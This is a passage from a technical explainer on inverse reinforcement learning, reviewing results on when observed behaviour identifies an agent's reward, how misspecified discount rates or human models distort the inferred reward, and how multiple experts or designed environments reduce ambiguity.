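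If rewards can also depend on how an action turns out, they can vary in a second way without changing the agent's choices. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calls this S′-redistribution. It shifts reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average fixed. In the shortcut example, illness has a 10% chance and a reward of −60, and staying healthy has a reward of 0, so the average is −6. An agent with a reward of 30 for falling ill and −10 for staying healthy also averages −6, so it makes the same choices.

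Two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by some combination of potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. An observer with the correct model of a Boltzmann-rational agent can get the reward wrong only by the first two. The inferred reward therefore ranks all policies as the true reward does, provided the discount rate and transition probabilities stay the same.

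Shaping can change which path a planner with a different discount factor takes at the fork. It can move all the reward to the moment of choice, so that stepping into the shortcut gives 7.36, starting on the detour gives 4.10, and home and illness give nothing. This reward perfectly reproduces the behaviour of the impatient agent (γ = 0.8, h = 60). A planner with γ = 0.99 would take the shortcut under this reward but the detour under the true one, where the detour is worth 9.61 and the shortcut 4.47.

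An observer can solve for h from choice frequencies only if they already know every other reward. Without that knowledge, IRL typically puts no upper or lower limit on the reward for any single step, as Skalse (2025) points out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. IRL reveals only how the rewards for different steps depend on one another. Knowing the true reward of just one action in every state would rule out potential shaping, but that knowledge must come from something other than the agent's choices.

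### The same problem for agents with present bias

Potential shaping depends on a fixed discount factor between one step and the next, which a hyperbolic agent doesn't have. With k = 1, the agent is indifferent between 2 units at the next step and 1 unit now. One step earlier, the same two rewards are worth 2/3 and 1/2 to it, so swapping one for the other changes how the agent values the path leading there.

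Skalse and Abate show that, for an agent that discounts non-exponentially, an observer can repair this by working backwards. After changing a reward near the end, the observer adjusts the rewards one step earlier to restore the agent's valuations there, and so on back to the start. This gives a different reward function that produces the same behaviour. No simple formula gives that function, because the value of an action to this agent doesn't follow from the value of the next state alone.

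To state what behaviour reveals, they define a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. For a naive agent, Q assumes that the agent will carry out whatever plan looks best now. For a sophisticated agent, Q uses what the agent will really do later. If several sophisticated policies exist, they fix on the one that mixes evenly between equally good actions. Two rewards differ by naive or sophisticated potential shaping if the corresponding Q-values satisfy

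Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s)

for some potential Φ. Every action in a state then gains or loses the same amount, so the gaps between actions, which are all that a Boltzmann-style agent responds to, don't change. Their Theorem 5 establishes that such a second reward exists for every reward and every potential. Theorems 6 and 7 establish that the behaviour of a noisy sophisticated or naive agent determines the reward up to this kind of shaping and no further.

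In the extreme case, an agent that cares only about immediate reward shows the observer which action it likes best in each state, and by how much, but not whether one state is better to be in than another, because it never gives up immediate reward to reach a better state. Adding 1,000 to every reward available in one state would not change this agent's behavior, but a planner that looks ahead would then give up immediate reward to reach that state.

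Theorems 8 and 9 generalise the two-option example. Suppose the observer watches an agent with discount function d₁ and wants to know what an agent with the same reward but discount function d₂ would do. Either agent can be resolute, naive or sophisticated. By Theorem 9, if the two discount functions differ in the weight they give to the next step relative to the present, then for every true reward, another reward produces the same behaviour under d₁ but different behaviour under d₂. If the weight of the next step also differs from an exponential discount factor γ, some reward with the same behaviour under d₁ has different optimal policies for an exponential discounter with that γ.

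The theorem applies to episodic environments, where every course of action ends within a fixed number of steps, as long as the transitions are non-trivial. This means that in at least one state, the agent's action affects its chance of reaching some non-terminal state. Almost any interesting environment meets this condition, including the fork and the two-option example.

Theorem 8 covers cases that Theorem 9 doesn't cover. For example, a hyperbolic agent with k = 1 and an exponential agent with γ = 0.5 both give the next step a weight of 1/2, so Theorem 9 doesn't apply. But the hyperbolic agent gives a reward two steps away a weight of 1/3, while the exponential agent gives it 1/4. By Theorem 8, any such difference within the longest possible episode makes the inference fail in some environment, though perhaps not in the one the observer is watching.

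These results undercut the long-run view, O'Donoghue and Rabin's proposal to judge an agent with present bias by setting its β to 1. (This β is their present-bias factor, not the reliability parameter above.) Applying this standard requires computing the best policy under a different discount function. With β = 0.8 and δ = 1, an agent offered 0.9 now or 1 at the next step takes the 0.9, because the later reward is worth only 0.8 to it. Under the long-run view, it should have waited. But it would make the same choice if the second option gave a reward of 0.8 now, and that choice would not be a mistake. So an observer who knows the agent's present bias exactly and has agreed to treat it as an error may still be unable to work out how to correct it.

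Skalse and Abate consider only episodic environments because hyperbolic weights shrink so slowly that their sum is infinite, which leaves the value of an endless stream of rewards undefined. They don't characterise exactly what resolute behaviour determines, since a resolute agent's action can depend on the time as well as the state. They also leave out attitudes to risk. More importantly, the theorems establish only that a rival reward exists, not that it is plausible. Its plausibility becomes the main point of dispute once the observer's model is also wrong.

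### What it means for a wrong model to be good enough

Let f be the observer's model of the agent's behaviour and g how the agent actually chooses. If the agent's true reward is R\*, the observer sees the policy g(R\*). The observer then infers a reward R_h that explains this policy under f, so f(R_h) = g(R\*). Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call f robust to misspecification with g if R_h is always close enough to R\*. They add three conditions to exclude odd cases: f must give good answers when it is correct, f must be able to explain anything that g produces, and f and g must differ.

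In the 2023 paper, two rewards are "close enough" in the weaker sense if they have the same optimal policies for a given environment and discount rate, and in the stronger sense if they rank all policies there in the same order. Under either definition, f is robust to g exactly when the agent behaves as f would predict for a reward that is close enough to the true one.

The three usual models fare very differently:

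| observer's model | same optimal policies | same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| always optimal | tolerates no error | tolerates no error |
| Boltzmann-rational | tolerates any agent that takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | tolerates only a wrong β |
| maximum-entropy | tolerates some errors, hard to describe simply | tolerates only a wrong weight on randomness |

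A maximum-entropy agent pursues its reward plus a bonus for keeping its behaviour random, both now and later. It resembles a Boltzmann-rational agent but also values keeping many options open in the future. The optimality model does badly even when it is correct, because rewards that share a best policy can rank other policies differently.

A blog post of the same name, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the Boltzmann model's useful tolerance with an epsilon-greedy agent, which usually takes the best action and otherwise picks at random. Suppose such an agent, with γ = 0.8 and h = 60, takes the shortcut 95% of the time. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 infers from these frequencies that the gap in value is 2.94, when it is actually 3.26, and that h is about 89 rather than 60. The observer still identifies the best route correctly.

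A wrong β is harmless only if the observer can rescale the whole reward to compensate. If the agent's β is 0.5 and the observer assumes 1, halving every reward explains the behaviour and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. But knowing that home is worth 10 makes the observer's estimate of h worse, because they can't halve that reward. The entire error then goes into their estimate for the illness, and they infer that h is about 212.

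### A slightly wrong discount rate

Neither standard of closeness allows for a wrong discount rate or wrong transition probabilities. In the 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate prove this for any model that is unaffected by potential shaping and S′-redistribution, which includes all three models above. They note that the result might make the problem look worse than it is, because requiring exactly the same optimal policies counts a tiny error as a complete failure. If the assumed rate is nearly right, they write, the inferred reward would "presumably" be similar to the true one.

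To test this, they needed a measure of distance between rewards. Euclidean distance between the lists of numbers doesn't work. Multiplying every number by 100 moves a reward far from the original without changing how it ranks policies, while a tiny reward and its negative are very close but rank policies in opposite orders.

The 2024 paper therefore uses a measure called STARC, which compares rewards after removing the differences that don't matter. For each reward, it takes the smallest of all the versions that differ by potential shaping and S′-redistribution, and scales that version to length 1. The STARC distance is half the Euclidean distance between the two results. A distance of 0 means the rewards rank policies identically, 1 means they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 means they are nearly unrelated, as most pairs of rewards are. The distance also gives upper and lower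 bounds on the worst loss from optimising one reward in place of the other.

STARC requires the user to choose a discount rate γ and a set of transition probabilities. The distance between the two rewards in the two-option example is 0 at γ = 0.4 and 1 at γ = 0.99.

Using this finer measure, Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer's discount rate γ differs from the agent's at all, no distance below 0.5 can be guaranteed, whatever rate is used to judge the result. This holds in every environment where actions affect what happens next, so the guess that small errors in γ do little damage was wrong.

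In the two-option example, the agent has γ = 0.40 and the observer assumes 0.41. Any reward function that fits under the observer's assumption still fits if B's immediate reward is raised by 41 and its reward one step later is lowered by 100, because these changes cancel at γ = 0.41. The observer's algorithm may therefore return the altered function. At the agent's γ of 0.40, the changes add 41 − 40 = 1 to the value of B, which is enough to put B ahead of A. If the error in γ is smaller, a larger alteration has the same effect.

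Judging the result at 0.41 doesn't help, because the agent's true reward could then contain a similar alteration that doesn't show in its behaviour at 0.40. The figure is 0.5 because two almost opposite rewards can produce the same behaviour, so any single answer the observer gives must be at least about half the full distance from one of them.

Wrong odds have the same effect through S′-redistribution. Suppose one agent gains 30 from illness and loses 10 from health, while another loses 60 from illness and gains nothing from health. If the chance of illness is 10%, they behave alike because both expect to lose 6. At 50%, the first expects to gain 10 and the second to lose 30. Skalse and Abate also construct two rewards that both favour going right on a grid where every move may slip sideways. If moves never slip, one reward still favours right but the other favours left.

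A third theorem in the 2024 paper concerns behaviour instead of parameters. Under any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, including the Boltzmann model, two policies can be arbitrarily similar and still come from rewards that rank policies in opposite orders. For example, an agent that takes the shortcut 50.1% of the time and one that takes it 49.9% of the time have opposite preferences. If β is known, the observer can tell that both are nearly indifferent, so mistaking one for the other does them little harm. STARC ignores the size of rewards, so it rates this mistake as the worst possible. The theorem matters more when β is unknown, because an agent that cares a great deal but chooses unreliably also looks indifferent.

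### What remains of the problem when only h is unknown

The rewards that make the inference fail in these proofs are strange, like a reward of 41 followed by a penalty of 100 in a choice between options worth 1 and 0.8. Skalse and Abate acknowledge in both papers that ruling out such rewards can remove the failure. For example, if the observer knows that only one kind of step carries any reward, a wrong discount rate does no harm, because it no longer affects which policy is best. But it is hard to be sure that the true reward is among those the observer allows.

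The shortcut example is an intermediate case. Suppose the observer knows that home is worth 10 and that only the illness carries any other reward, and that they also know β = 1 and the true odds. Potential shaping is then impossible, and each assumed discount rate leads to exactly one value of h. From the choice frequencies of the impatient agent (γ = 0.8, h = 60), the observer would infer:

| γ the observer assumes | inferred h |
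|---|---|
| 0.75 | 191 |
| 0.79 | 79 |
| 0.80 (correct) | 60 |
| 0.81 | 44 |
| 0.85 | 1 |

The estimate now improves steadily as the assumed rate approaches the true one, so the theorem's unlimited errors no longer occur. But an error of 0.05 in the assumed rate is still enough to hide almost all of the agent's aversion to illness. Skalse and Abate note that estimates of people's discount rates vary fairly widely, so an error of this size would be easy to make.

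### A guarantee for models that are nearly right

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask the same question in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* and reach a more hopeful answer. They infer the reward's parameters θ by maximum likelihood and measure the error as the squared distance between the inferred and true θ. They measure the error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the true and assumed policies assign to the person's actions.

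Their first theorem is as negative as any result in Skalse and Abate. When actions are continuous, for any assumed model and any set of observed actions, there is a human who differs arbitrarily little from the model, is likely to have produced those actions, and has a true reward so far from the inferred one that the squared error exceeds half the largest possible.

The construction makes this human overvalue exactly the actions in the data. In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and θ controls whether they prefer low or high numbers. The observer sees the person pick 1 and infers a θ close to 1. The person's θ is actually close to 0, but they overvalue a tiny region around 1 by a factor of a billion. Because the region is so small, their policy is almost the same as the one the observer assumes. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely,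 since the bias has to match the data after the fact.

Their second theorem excludes these cases with two assumptions. One is that a single reward fits the data best under the true model. The other is strong log-concavity, which requires the log-probability of each action to curve downward, as a function of θ, at least as fast as some constant c > 0. This prevents an action from becoming less likely as a parameter rises and then more likely again. Under these assumptions,

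expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between the true and assumed policies.

The average runs over the states the person actually visits, so errors about situations that never arise don't count. For a person whose discount rate is γ\* and an observer who assumes γ̃, Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence itself, by

2|A|R_max × |γ̃ − γ\*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*)),

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest reward. A smaller error in the discount rate therefore guarantees a smaller error in the reward.

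The strength of this guarantee depends on c, which is tiny for the shortcut-taker. The illness is unlikely and far away, so raising h by 1 changes the gap between the two routes by only about 0.011. At the fork alone, with h = 60 and an assumed γ of 0.85, the agent takes the shortcut 96% of the time and the model predicts 89%, a KL divergence of about 0.035. If the candidate values of h include 60, c is at most about 0.000004, and the theorem's limit on the error in h is at least 130. The actual error is 59. The general formula for the divergence is looser still, giving an upper limit of 400 when the actual divergence is about 0.035.

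Log-concavity can also fail in ordinary settings. Hong and colleagues describe a 3 × 3 grid where going up is the best move if the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. They warn that anyone who relies on the bound where its conditions fail could make catastrophic errors without knowing it.

### Their tests with simulated and human players

Hong and colleagues then tested whether natural biases behave like the adversarial construction or like the bound. Their first tests used three 8 × 4 grids. A goal gave a reward of 3, a nearer waypoint gave 1, and lava gave nothing and trapped the agent. The agent slipped in an unintended direction on 30% of moves. The observer knew everything except the goal's reward, which it had to choose from 64 candidates between 1 and 4.

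One simulated agent underestimated the chance of slipping, so it took a dangerous route to the distant goal. Another was myopic, with a discount rate below the 0.98 the observer assumed, and tended to settle for the waypoint. These agents resemble the misinformed and the impatient traveller at the fork. In both cases, the error in the inferred value rose with the size of the bias, but less than proportionally to the divergence between the policies. A small divergence never came with a large error in the reward.

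The other tests used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's horizontal position, with 32 candidate values on a scale from 0 to 1, and each dataset contained 10,000 observations. The simulated players either misjudged how strongly the engines push sideways or hadn't finished learning the game. The results followed the same pattern as on the grids.

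For the human test, Hong and colleagues recorded 10 people playing a version with simplified controls and trained a policy to imitate them. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. An observer who assumes such a flight is nearly optimal would place the pad too close to the centre. Hong and colleagues then changed the observer's model in stages from near-optimal play to the policy trained on the players, and the error in the inferred pad position fell as the model improved.

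This is good evidence that human clumsiness needn't resemble the adversarial case, but it bears less directly on risky shortcuts. The players' bias was about physics, its consequences followed within seconds, and nothing in the game tempted them to accept a later harm for an early gain. In every test the observer also had only one unknown number to find, so potential shaping couldn't arise. The best model in the human test was the imitated policy, which a real observer wouldn't have, because building it for every possible pad position requires already knowing the goals.

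### Whether the two results conflict

The theorems are compatible. Hong and colleagues assume that one reward fits best, explicitly set aside the problem of ambiguity, and bound an average over datasets. Skalse and Abate allow every reward function and ask for a guarantee that holds for every possible true reward, so the failures they prove come from the ambiguity.

They also define a small error differently. In the 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate object that rewards close in Euclidean distance can rank policies in opposite orders, that a unique best-fitting reward is rare in practice, and that log-concavity is "rather opaque". The first objection matters a great deal for a reward with thousands of separate entries, but little when the parameter is the position of a landing pad, where an error of 0.01 is small in any sense. Hong and colleagues had considered measuring error by performance instead,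 but concluded that no bound was possible without knowing where the reward would be used, since some environments amplify any small difference between rewards.

They disagree about how seriously to take the rewards and biases that their constructions require. Skalse and Abate conclude that reliable inference about real people may be prohibitively difficult to guarantee, because no model of human behaviour will ever be exactly right. Hong and colleagues conclude that better models of people will lead to better inferences. Their conclusion is more convincing where the observer has good independent reasons to limit the reward to a few parameters, and where behaviour responds strongly to each of them. An observer who fits a flexible reward function, such as a large neural network, lacks these safeguards. The shortcut-taker's case meets the first condition but not the second, because its choices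 hardly respond to h.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a longer paper in which Skalse and Abate (2024) unify their results, cites experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which a wrong model led to large errors that shrank as the model improved. The table of inferred values of h has the same pattern, so for the same agent, a wrong model can cause large errors and improving the model can reduce them.

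### Later extensions

Recent work has mostly made the terms of this disagreement more precise. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) separates behavioural misspecification, where the agent doesn't choose as the model assumes, from statistical misspecification, where the functions the observer fits are too simple to represent the right answer. Its error bounds apply within the assumed model of choice. If that model is wrong, the method still converges on a well-defined reward, which may not be the agent's own. An observer of the fork who assumes γ = 0.85 would converge on a reward with h = 1.

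*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) instead learns the behavioural model from data. Its guarantee assumes that the training demonstrations come from the same behavioural model as the demonstrations being interpreted, so the observer needs examples of agents that are impatient in the same way. The paper also summarises Skalse and Abate as showing that a wrong model almost always produces a wrong reward. This overstates their result, since the Boltzmann model recovers the right optimal policies from a wide class of agents that do not follow it.

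The most recent guarantee, in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), applies when the observer can choose which of several environments to watch the agent in. It bounds the worst loss from planning with the inferred reward in any of those environments. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the agent is optimal apart from a known degree of randomness. If the agent does worse than this, the bound grows by an amount proportional to the value the agent loses through its behaviour.

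This avoids the main objection to Hong and colleagues' measure, because a small error now means a small loss. It helps most with agents whose mistakes lose them little reward. By the standard of a planner with γ = 0.99, the impatient agent at the fork loses 5.14 on every trip, more than half of what the detour is worth. A bound that grows in proportion to that loss therefore allows a large error about h.

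## Proofs about the environment: which settings reveal the goal

An agent's choice at a single fork gives only an upper bound on h, and that bound depends on the discount rate the observer assumes. The observer can learn much more by watching the same agent at several forks, as long as the forks differ in the right way.

### Four versions of the fork

The impatient agent again has γ = 0.8 and h = 60. Home is still worth 10 and lies one step away by the shortcut or four by the detour. Only the chance of illness p and its delay D change. The agent always picks the option it values more, so each choice puts a limit on h.

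| setting | p | D | choice | h if γ = 0.80 | h if γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10 | shortcut | below 364 | below 3.25 |
| B | 20% | 2 | detour | above 30.5 | above 1.5 |
| C | 10% | 2 | shortcut | below 61 | below 3.0 |
| D | 40% | 10 | shortcut | below 91 | below 0.81 |

An observer who knows that γ is 0.8 can conclude that h lies between 30.5 and 61. Settings B and C supply both limits.

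An observer who assumes γ = 0.99 and sees only A, B and C concludes that h lies between 1.5 and 3.0. The three choices are consistent with each other, so the observer has no reason to doubt this conclusion, but the true h is at least twenty times larger. Only setting D shows the error, because it requires h to be below 0.81, while B requires it to be above 1.5.

B and D conflict with patience for any value of h. For the same saving of time, the agent refuses a 20% chance of illness two steps away but accepts a 40% chance ten steps away. The illness must therefore weigh more in B than in D:

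0.2γ²h > 0.4γ¹⁰h, so γ⁸ < 1/2, and γ < 0.917.

Both h and the value of home cancel. For every γ below 0.917, setting B also requires h to be above about 12.5. So an observer who knows only this bound on the discount rate can tell that the agent minds the illness more than it likes being home.

These four choices put no upper limit on h if γ is unknown, because a sufficiently impatient agent would take the shortcut in C no matter how bad the illness was. A fifth fork, with p = 70% and D = 10, would provide a limit. The agent refuses that shortcut, and comparing this with its choice in C gives γ > 0.784, which leaves h between 12.5 and 66.

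Choice frequencies would settle the matter. If the agent is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, its log-odds of taking the shortcut are 3.26 in A, −3.78 in B, 0.06 in C and 1.33 in D. The difference between C and B equals β × 0.1γ²h, and the difference between A and D equals β × 0.3γ¹⁰h. Dividing the second difference by the first gives 3γ⁸ = 0.503, so the observer can find γ = 0.8 without knowing β or h. The remaining equations then give h = 60 and β = 1. However, the agent takes the shortcut in B only about 2% of the time, so the observer would need many trials to measure those odds accurately.

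All of this assumes that the agent discounts exponentially and knows the true odds. A hyperbolic agent with k = 1 and h = 60 would make the same four choices, and an observer who used that model would put h between 45 and 82.5. Assuming the wrong discount function causes little error here, but overlooking an agent's false belief can cause far more. A patient agent with γ = 0.99 and h = 2 would also make all four choices if it mistook the 40% chance in D for 10%. If the agent misjudged all the odds by the same factor, the limit on γ would still hold, since that factor cancels as h does, but the estimate of h would be wrong by that factor.

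### What a second discount rate or environment adds

The calculations for the four forks also assume that only home and illness carry any reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) allows a separate reward for every action in every state. The observer knows that the agent is a maximum-entropy agent, how strongly it favors randomness, its discount rate and the transition probabilities.

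With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves n free numbers, one per state. Cao and colleagues prove that the observer can choose any value v(s) for each state, and that exactly one reward then fits both those values and the policy:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v at the next state),

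where λ is the weight the agent puts on randomness. Changing v amounts to potential shaping. If v is the same in every state, the result is a reward for an agent that has no need to look ahead. Cao and colleagues remark that many maximum-entropy IRL methods tacitly make this choice and so treat the demonstrator as myopic.

A second discount rate can remove the freedom. In the earlier two-option example, an agent with γ = 0.4 that could take 1 unit now behaved the same whether the alternative, B, paid 2 units a step later or 0.8 at once. Now add a second agent with the same rewards and γ = 0.9. It values B at 1.8 if the payment comes later and at 0.8 if it comes at once, so with β = 1 it picks B 69% of the time in one case and 45% in the other. If the observer knows what the other option pays, and writes b₀ for B's immediate reward and b₁ for its later one, the two agents supply two equations:

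b₀ + 0.4b₁ = 0.8 and b₀ + 0.9b₁ = 1.8.

The only solution is b₀ = 0 and b₁ = 2.

In general, two agents who share a reward reveal it, up to an added constant, if their discount rates or environments are "value-distinguishing". To test this, assign a number w(s) to each state in the first environment and w̃(s) in the second, and suppose that

w(s) − γ × (expected w at the next state) = w̃(s) − γ̃ × (expected w̃ at the next state)

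for every state and action. The pair is value-distinguishing if this can happen only when w or w̃ is constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the condition in terms of shaping. If shaping the true reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second gives the same new reward both times, the observer can't tell the new reward from the true one. The condition requires that no such pair of potentials exists, apart from trivial ones, so no change to the reward beyond an added constant can go unnoticed in both environments at once. The leftover constant is harmless, because these agents never stop acting and collect it whatever they do.

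The theorem allows one other outcome: no reward fits both agents. This is useful to an observer who may have the wrong model. With three or more actions, there are more equations than unknowns, so the equations will often have no solution if the observer assumes the wrong discount rate, much as happened in setting D for the observer who assumed 0.99.

Cao and colleagues tested this on a random problem with ten states and five actions. Their algorithm first used the policy of an agent with γ = 0.95 and found rewards that reproduced the policy almost exactly but didn't match the true reward. When they added the policy of an agent with γ = 0.25, the algorithm recovered the true reward up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large.

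The large gap between those two discount rates matters. Cao and colleagues point out that similar environments give nearly the same equations, so small errors in measuring the policies become large errors in the reward. In the two-option example, if the second agent had γ = 0.41 instead of 0.9, an error of 0.01 in measuring how much it values B would move the estimate of b₁ by a full unit. It is also hard to find two people who differ only in patience, so watching one person in two environments is more realistic. Rawat and Rust list the same ambiguity among the problems economists face. The economists' remedy, an exclusion restriction, also requires something that changes the agent's future prospects without changing the reward.

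A single environment can sometimes reveal the goal. When an agent has a fixed deadline, its policy changes as the deadline approaches, so each remaining length of time works somewhat like a separate environment. Cao and colleagues prove that the policy reveals a reward that stays the same over time if the observer knows what the agent receives at the end. Their proof assumes that the agent can reach every state at one common time step and that different sequences of actions divide its time among the states in sufficiently varied ways.

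### A test for the condition, and what to do when it fails

The value-distinguishing condition is hard to check directly, but Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) reduce it to a matrix rank calculation in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Let T¹ₐ and T²ₐ be the transition probability matrices for action a in the two environments, and let I be the identity matrix. The test places I − γ₁T¹ₐ and I − γ₂T²ₐ side by side for each action, then stacks these pairs for all actions. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank of the stack, the number of independent equations in it, is 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. The test extends to any number of experts.

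If two experts share an environment and differ only in their discount rates, the test is whether actions lead to different enough states. It fails if the states can be assigned numbers, not all equal, so that in every state all actions lead to the same expected number. The fork fails badly because the agent has a choice at only one point. After that it walks on, so two agents' choices there can't show how reward is spread over the steps that follow. Rolland and colleagues also give a test for rewards built from a few known features, and inferring the reward in the fork requires a restriction of that kind, such as the assumption that only home and illness matter.

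An observer can't identify some rewards, no matter how many experts it watches. This happens when part of the state changes regardless of what anyone does. A walker who dislikes rain equally everywhere behaves just like one who doesn't mind it, since neither can affect the rain. The ambiguity becomes a problem only when an assistant can put a roof over the path and needs to know whether the walker would care.

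An observer may not need the exact reward, though. Rolland and colleagues prove that any reward that fits two experts will also produce optimal behaviour in a third environment exactly when watching an expert there would reveal nothing more about the reward. Skalse and Abate showed that one impatient agent's behaviour doesn't determine what a patient agent with the same reward would do. But it follows from Rolland and colleagues' result that if two agents share a reward and an environment and have different known discount rates, their policies together determine the best policy at every other discount rate. This requires the environment to have at least one action that can be taken before or after any other action without changing where the agent is likely to end up. Moves near the edge of a grid world break this requirement, but Rolland and colleagues found that the prediction still worked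 in a grid world.

Tests of the theory used simulated experts whose policies were known exactly. All 100 random problems with 18 states and five actions passed the rank test for identifying the reward. In a grid with changing wind, no number of experts could reveal the reward, but four experts who had faced different winds were enough to find the best policy for any other wind. In a model of a firm choosing how much to invest, the rank was 552, short of the 799 needed to identify the reward, but knowing that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment was enough to recover the weights exactly.

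### Observers who choose the environment

The observer may be able to infer the agent's goal better by designing the environments. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates ambiguity that no experiment can remove, such as the units of reward, from ambiguity that remains only because the observer hasn't run the right experiment. It assumes that the agent is always optimal and that reward depends only on the state. If the observer can set the transition probabilities freely, the number of experiments needed to find every state's reward to within ε grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states.

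Their method first pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in one state of a pair or move to the other. Each round eliminates half the candidates for the best state, and the same procedure finds the worst. The observer then offers the agent a choice between staying in another state s and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. By adjusting α until the agent switches, the observer finds where s lies between the two extremes.

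The observer doesn't need to know γ here, because both options pay out on the same schedule. The same method works for the shortcut-taker. The observer can offer it a choice between nothing and a gamble that, one step later, makes it ill with probability q and gets it home otherwise. It accepts if 10(1 − q) > qh, so with h = 60 it accepts only when q is below 1/7. Ten such choices, each halving the range of q, would locate h to within about half a unit. This would work for a hyperbolic agent too, since any discount function gives equal weight to two outcomes at the same delay. The estimate would still be wrong if the agent misjudged q or had a taste for risk.

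Most observers can't set the probability of every outcome, so Amin and Singh also consider a more realistic version in which the observer can only build walls in a maze. Some goals then take longer to reach than others, so the discount rate, γ, matters again. Suppose an agent goes to a goal 4 steps away instead of another 11 steps away. If γ is 0.8, the nearer goal is worth at least 21% as much to the agent as the farther one. If γ is 0.99, it is worth at least 93% as much.

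Amin and Singh propose choosing, at each round, the maze guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of the remaining rewards. They prove that this greedy rule needs at most a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible plan. They tested it on a 10 × 10 grid where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the agent's γ of 0.8 was known. With the best single maze, the largest error in any square's reward stayed above 5. After 25 mazes chosen at random, it was about 0.97. The greedy rule reached that error after 16 mazes and reduced it to 0.27 after 25. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) continues this work, aiming to handle tasks that the observer hasn't yet seen.

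In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) choose environments using the observer's current beliefs about the reward function. They pick the one where the observer's best policy under those beliefs would fall furthest short, on average, of what it could achieve if it knew the reward function, and then watch the expert there. If this expected shortfall drops to zero in every available environment, optimizing for the average of the reward functions the observer still considers possible gives an optimal policy in all of them.

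One of their tests used a maze with three goals and several strips of lava. In a fixed maze, the expert always walked to the nearest goal, so the observer never learned about the others. Three mazes chosen by their method revealed all three goals and all the lava. Random mazes didn't reveal all of these, and the observer learned nothing from the ones that had no route to a goal.

They also tested the method on simulated movement tasks. The observer saw 50 demonstrations, then had to train a policy for environments where it had never watched the expert. On the scale below, 100 is the expert's performance and 0 is a random policy's.

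| how the observer picked environments | maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| by expected loss | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| at random | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| one environment only | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |

Using several environments helped in every task except the maze, where randomly chosen environments did no better than a single one. Choosing them carefully helped only in the maze and Swimmer. In Swimmer, copying the expert's actions scored 130, so the reward wasn't needed there.

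The four forks show a weakness in both methods. After seeing A, B and C, the observer who assumes γ = 0.99 expects the agent to refuse the shortcut in D, whichever of the remaining values of h is correct. By either method's criterion, D would therefore be uninformative, so neither method would give a reason to choose it, although D is the only setting that would reveal that the assumed discount rate is wrong. Treating γ as another unknown fixes this, because an observer who is unsure about γ can't predict the choice in D and so has a reason to test it.

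In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that Amin and Singh's result assumes that the agent sees its whole environment, maximises utility perfectly and keeps the same goal in every new environment, and that the observer is free to intervene. They think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

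### Agents that are only known to be imperfect

It might be safer to assume less about how the agent chooses. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) requires only a declared limit ε on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour. The observer keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits, and these rewards form the feasible reward set.

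This can be done with linear constraints. Let d(s, a) be the share of discounted time that a demonstrator spends taking action a in state s, so that its return under a reward r is the sum of r(s, a)d(s, a), written r·d. A reward is feasible if one can assign a value v(s) to each state such that

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ × (expected v at the next state) for every state and action, and

(1 − γ) × (average v at the start) − r·d ≤ ε for every demonstrator.

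The first line makes v at least as high as the best achievable value, so the second limits how far the demonstrator can fall short of that value. Standard software can search such a set quickly.

Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the set. Kim and colleagues prove that the set must shrink if the new demonstrator spends a share α of its discounted time on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator has tried, and if its limit ε is below α divided by the number of pairs already tried. This threshold depends on the scale of the rewards, which they fix by requiring all rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1.

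The aim is for the remaining rewards to favour the truly optimal behaviour. One guarantee applies when some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to that behaviour. A second guarantee, based on coverage, doesn't need any demonstrator to be nearly optimal. It requires that, for each wrong reward, some demonstrator is close to its limit under a correct reward. Switching from the correct reward to the wrong one must also raise the value of the optimal behaviour relative to that demonstrator's. The demonstrator would then exceed its limit under the wrong reward, which rules that reward out.

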